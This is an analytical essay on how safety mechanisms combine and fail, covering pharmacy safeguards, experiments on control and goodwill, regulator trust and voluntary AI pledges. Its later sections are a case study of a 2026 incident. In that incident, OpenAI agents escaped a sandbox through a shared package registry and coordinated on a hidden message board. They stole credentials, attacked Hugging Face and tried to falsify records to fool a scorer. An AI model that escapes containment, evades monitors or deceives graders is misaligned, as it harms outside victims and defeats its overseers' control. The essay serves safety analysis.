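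Some mechanisms achieve nothing separately. A regulator might have a test that finds 80% of faulty products but no authority to keep them off the market, or it might have the authority but no test:

| Faulty products kept off the market | No authority to act | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|
| **No test** | 0% | 0% |
| **Test** | 0% | 80% |

Here the test adds nothing without the authority and 80 points with it, so the two are complements. Safeguards tend to be substitutes when any one of them is enough to stop a fault, and complements when stopping it takes all of them. Audits and laws are mostly complements, because an auditor can find a fault but usually can't make the company fix it.

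Whether two safeguards are complements or substitutes also depends on what V measures. If V measures the proportional reduction in misses, the checker and the second pharmacist are neither, because each cuts misses to a tenth with or without the other. If V measures the chance that nothing gets through, they are complements. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and needs only one to succeed. A single safeguard that misses 10% will stop all 100 about once in 38,000 times, so it is nearly worthless alone. Two such safeguards together will stop all 100 about 37% of the time.

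A hospital pharmacy should normally judge its two safeguards by the number of patients harmed, which makes them substitutes, since each prevents less harm when the other is in place. A company trying to keep thousands of AI agents inside a sandbox should care about the chance that any of them escapes, and adding a second barrier may reduce that chance far more than adding the first did.

### When safeguards fail together

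These figures hold only if the safeguards fail independently. Common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, can remove most of the benefit of adding a second safeguard.

If two safeguards each miss 1,000 of 10,000 dangerous prescriptions and their mistakes are unrelated, about 100 prescriptions, or 1%, get past both. If half of each safeguard's misses instead have a shared cause, such as an error in a drug database that both use, those 500 prescriptions get past both. Each safeguard also misses 500 of the other 9,500, and about 26 of those misses coincide by chance. In total, about 526 prescriptions get past both, or just over 5%.

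| Safeguards, each missing 1,000 of 10,000 | Missed by all of them |
|---|---|
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 100 |
| Two, with half of their misses from a shared cause | 526 |
| Three, with half of their misses from the same shared cause | 501 |
| Two, with a tenth of their misses from a shared cause | 182 |

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. The hospital would do much better to keep its two safeguards and correct most of the errors in the database.

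AI safeguards can easily fail for the same reason. A developer, its auditor and a regulator may all rely on the same benchmark, so all three would miss a dangerous ability that the benchmark doesn't measure. Evaluators who depend on the same few companies for income or access share a reason to be lenient. An AI model that checks another model may share its blind spots, especially if the same developer trained both.

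Buying the second model from a different company may not solve this. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies.

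One way to find shared causes of failure is to list each safeguard's trusted base, meaning everything it depends on, and look for overlap. A hospital's own test and an auditor's certificate both depend on the model behaving as usual when it recognises a test. A small program that rejects any order above a maximum dose doesn't depend on that, so combining it with either safeguard gives better protection, at least against overdoses, than combining the test with the certificate.

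### Whether control drives out goodwill

Mechanisms can also change how people treat each other. If engineers take pride in reporting faults, a manager who starts monitoring them might catch the careless ones but offend the rest. The monitoring would then replace some of the goodwill it was meant to support.

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a simple game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum gift or leave the agent free. Different groups played with different minimums:

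| Minimum the principal could set | Average gift when the principal set it | Average gift when the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 17.4 |

A low required minimum reduced giving overall. It forced the most selfish agents to give a little, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A high minimum increased giving overall, because it raised the smallest gifts by more than the others fell.

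Later experiments found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not by enough to make control a clear mistake. The effect seems to be real, but its size depends on who is playing.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found a similar problem outside the laboratory, in a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After the first four weeks, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the fine ended in the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the other four centres. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine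 let them think of lateness as a service they could buy. A much larger fine might have reduced lateness.

Research on business contracts, by contrast, suggests that contracts and trust tend to reinforce each other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002) surveyed managers whose companies bought information services from outside suppliers. Companies with more detailed contracts also tended to have more open and cooperative relationships with their suppliers, and managers who reported more of either were more satisfied with the service. Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau (2015) combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations and also concluded that contracts and trust generally complement each other.

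There is a lot of this evidence, but most of it shows only that contracts and trust occur together, not that they are complements. Good managers might write careful contracts and also treat their suppliers well, even if neither practice made the other more valuable. The experiments can show that control caused people to give less, but the players were usually strangers in a short game, with no future relationship to protect.

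The results may be compatible. Both sides negotiate a contract, and it can settle what each expects before a disagreement starts, whereas the principal in the game imposed a minimum on someone who had done nothing wrong. This difference suggests that control does less damage when the people under it help write the rules, or when the same rules apply to everyone.

These findings probably apply to the staff of AI companies, since the research on contracts also concerned people at work. The risk is greatest for help that no rule can require. An engineer who notices something odd in another team's experiment may mention it because she cares, but she may stop doing so if her company treats her as a suspect. She has little reason to take a legal duty to keep records personally, because it applies to every developer. The day-care study also suggests that a company might treat a small fine for hiding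 faults as an ordinary expense.

The same argument may not apply to AI models, because there is no good evidence that they resent supervision. A model trained on human writing might still imitate people who do, and developers could test for this by giving it the same tasks with and without a notice that someone is watching. Models often behave better when they think they are being tested, which is the opposite of what resentment would produce.

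Control can have a different hidden drawback with models, because it gives them something to evade. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this in the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test and believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check whether they had obtained the answers properly, so many looked for ways to falsify those records. METR understood that no such check existed. Believing in the check didn't make the agents honest, because they were still trying to get a passing score, and it gave them a reason to deceive as well as cheat. A check works better when the system has no strong incentive to get around it, so engineers should fix the incentive as well as improve the check.

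### What users' trust does to regulators

Control also depends on the people who exercise it. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Han, Powers and colleagues modelled users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. Enforcement is expensive, so a regulator may prefer to do nothing. As in the spot-check model, players tend to copy whoever earns more.

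*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets out the payoffs for a closely related game. A user who trusts a safe system gains a benefit, *b*. If the developer has ignored the rules, the user gets *ε* × *b* instead, where *ε* is a number no greater than 1 and may be negative. Suppose that a user who stays away gets nothing, and that a share *c* of developers follow the rules. Trusting then pays on average if:

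*c* + (1 − *c*)*ε* > 0

If *ε* is −0.5, meaning an unsafe system harms the user half as much as a safe one would help, users benefit from trusting AI when more than a third of developers follow the rules. If *ε* is −2, more than two-thirds must follow them. Users therefore have a greater need for someone to enforce the rules when the product is more dangerous.

If users trust every system, regulators gain nothing from enforcing the rules and may stop. Han, Powers and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One is for governments to reward regulators who enforce the rules, which produced some safe development and some trust as long as the systems weren't too risky. The other is for users to trust AI only when its regulators have a good record, which led to effective regulation, safe development and trust as long as enforcement wasn't too expensive.

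In this model, regulation and careful users are complements. Careful users would have no reliable regulator to look for if none enforced the rules, and regulators would have little reason to enforce them if nobody noticed whether they did. This challenges Knowles and Richards, who want the public to be able to leave such judgements to the institution. They could answer that people need to judge only the regulator, not every product. But people may not do even that, since the Pew survey found high confidence in regulation even in a country with no AI-specific law.

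*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* had language models play the three roles. They were less trusting and broke the rules more often than the players in the mathematical model, and letting users' trust depend on regulators' reputations sometimes made cooperation worse. The results varied with the language model. This is weak evidence about human regulators, but it suggests that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how players respond to one another. For example, if users abandon AI after one bad report, a regulator may gain nothing by improving.

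Users can also become less careful after good experiences with a system. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and AI companies, warns that companies may then shift more and more risk onto users.

### Whether pledges delay laws or prepare them

AI companies often make voluntary pledges before governments pass laws. Such a pledge could substitute for a law by persuading people that they don't need one, or it could give legislators a draft to work from.

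The best evidence that pledges delay laws comes from environmental policy. In experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) told some participants that companies had adopted a voluntary programme. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A joint promise by the leading AI companies, such as the White House accord of September 2026, is therefore the kind of pledge most likely to reduce demand for a law.

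Delaying a law isn't always bad. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) took higher membership in conservation groups as a sign that an American state was more likely to regulate, and found that companies cut toxic emissions more in states with higher membership. In their theory, a company may do enough voluntarily that nobody has to bear the expense of getting a law passed. But the company acts because the law is a real possibility, so if its pledge removed that possibility, the company could lose its reason to keep the pledge.

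California's SB 53 shows how a pledge can prepare the way for a law. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The pledges gave legislators working examples, and companies that already had frameworks could hardly claim that writing one was impossible.

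The law also kept some of the pledges' weaknesses. Each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still weaken a demanding promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Legislators who start from what companies already do may require little more.

It is impossible to know how much AI companies' pledges have delayed legislation, because nobody can observe which laws would have passed without them. Governments can reduce the risk of delay by giving a pledge an expiry date and deciding in advance what will replace it. A pledge is also more useful to legislators if it produces records, such as audit and incident reports, that show which requirements work.

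### How the safeguards failed in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several safeguards in July 2026, when its agents escaped a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of chances to stop them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
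| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation but advise that the evaluation needn't stop. |
| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the package registry, the service that supplies their software. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
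| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own. |

The June alert resembles the test without authority. OpenAI's tool detected suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but this achieved little because nobody stopped the evaluation. Signs of hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking skill. The staff who investigated in June knew that agents were using the registry as a message board, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand this in early July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

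OpenAI wanted the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and stop them from communicating with each other. Both barriers failed together because they depended on the same package registry, which many agents shared. Once agents found ways to misuse it, they could reach the internet and exchange messages. Rebuilding the registry fixed the weaknesses that staff had found, but both barriers still depended on it, and within two days the agents had found new weaknesses.

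OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters and automatic reviewers that protect its commercial products. Filters and a sandbox are partly substitutes, because a leak in the sandbox matters less if a filter stops the model from exploiting it. Running the models without filters therefore made OpenAI much more dependent on the sandbox.

The agents' cooperation made matters worse. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and together reached results that none could have reached alone. In an invented example, 1,200 agents face two unrelated barriers, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through each one. If every agent has to get through both barriers by itself, the chance that at least one escapes is about 0.12%. If the agents tell each other what they find, one can open the first barrier for everyone and another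 can open the second, which raises the chance of an escape to about 49%.

#### Who noticed

OpenAI's monitoring did not identify the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, largely with AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model sorted Hugging Face's security records to pick out unusual activity, and other AI agents then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries.

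On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about activity inside the company's systems and found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

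Each company had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face's monitoring was also a good second safeguard because it didn't depend on OpenAI's registry, staff or assumptions. But OpenAI had neither arranged nor paid for that monitoring, and a less capable victim might not have noticed the attack.

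#### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for this review and limited the period it covered. The review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say whether the omissions mattered, and it stated that none was important to its conclusions apart from those it noted. METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators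 in future. It said this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its findings.

OpenAI and METR still disagreed about why the agents attacked. OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since they had already found a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer would reject them. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would do little to prevent such attacks, because the agents' real difficulty was an impossible task and a scorer they hoped to fool. Both organizations agreed that impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

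Readers have only OpenAI's account of its safeguards. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it examined. These claims may be true, but OpenAI made them after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims. The two reports complement each other by covering different subjects, but METR's does not independently assess whether OpenAI's repairs will work.

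METR's investigation also had a possible common cause of failure, because it relied on a model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' work to read, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious.

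METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to protect other agents, but couldn't rule it out. The researchers checked the model's work where they could, warned readers about the problem, and said that people could not have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. Another developer's model might have had different blind spots, though OpenAI would presumably have had to agree to show it confidential records.

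After the incident, METR called for broader independent investigations. The Decoder reports that these would also examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. OpenAI looked for such causes itself and found that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that some of those runs had rewarded agents for cheating. An outside investigator with access to the same records could check OpenAI's findings.

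#### What changed

OpenAI removed the shared registry from the research environment involved. It is moving high-risk work into more isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so one failure won't open both. OpenAI says in its report that safeguards for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another.

It also changed what happens after an alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags concerning behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on duty let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule may interrupt some harmless experiments, but it provides the link between detection and action that was missing in June.

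Some of the new safeguards could still fail together. OpenAI relies on models' written reasoning to detect misconduct, and plans to use its own models to search for weaknesses in its sandboxes. If a new model hid its reasoning and found a weakness that OpenAI's other models tended to miss, it could get past both safeguards. Outside testers using different tools would be more likely to find what OpenAI's models miss.
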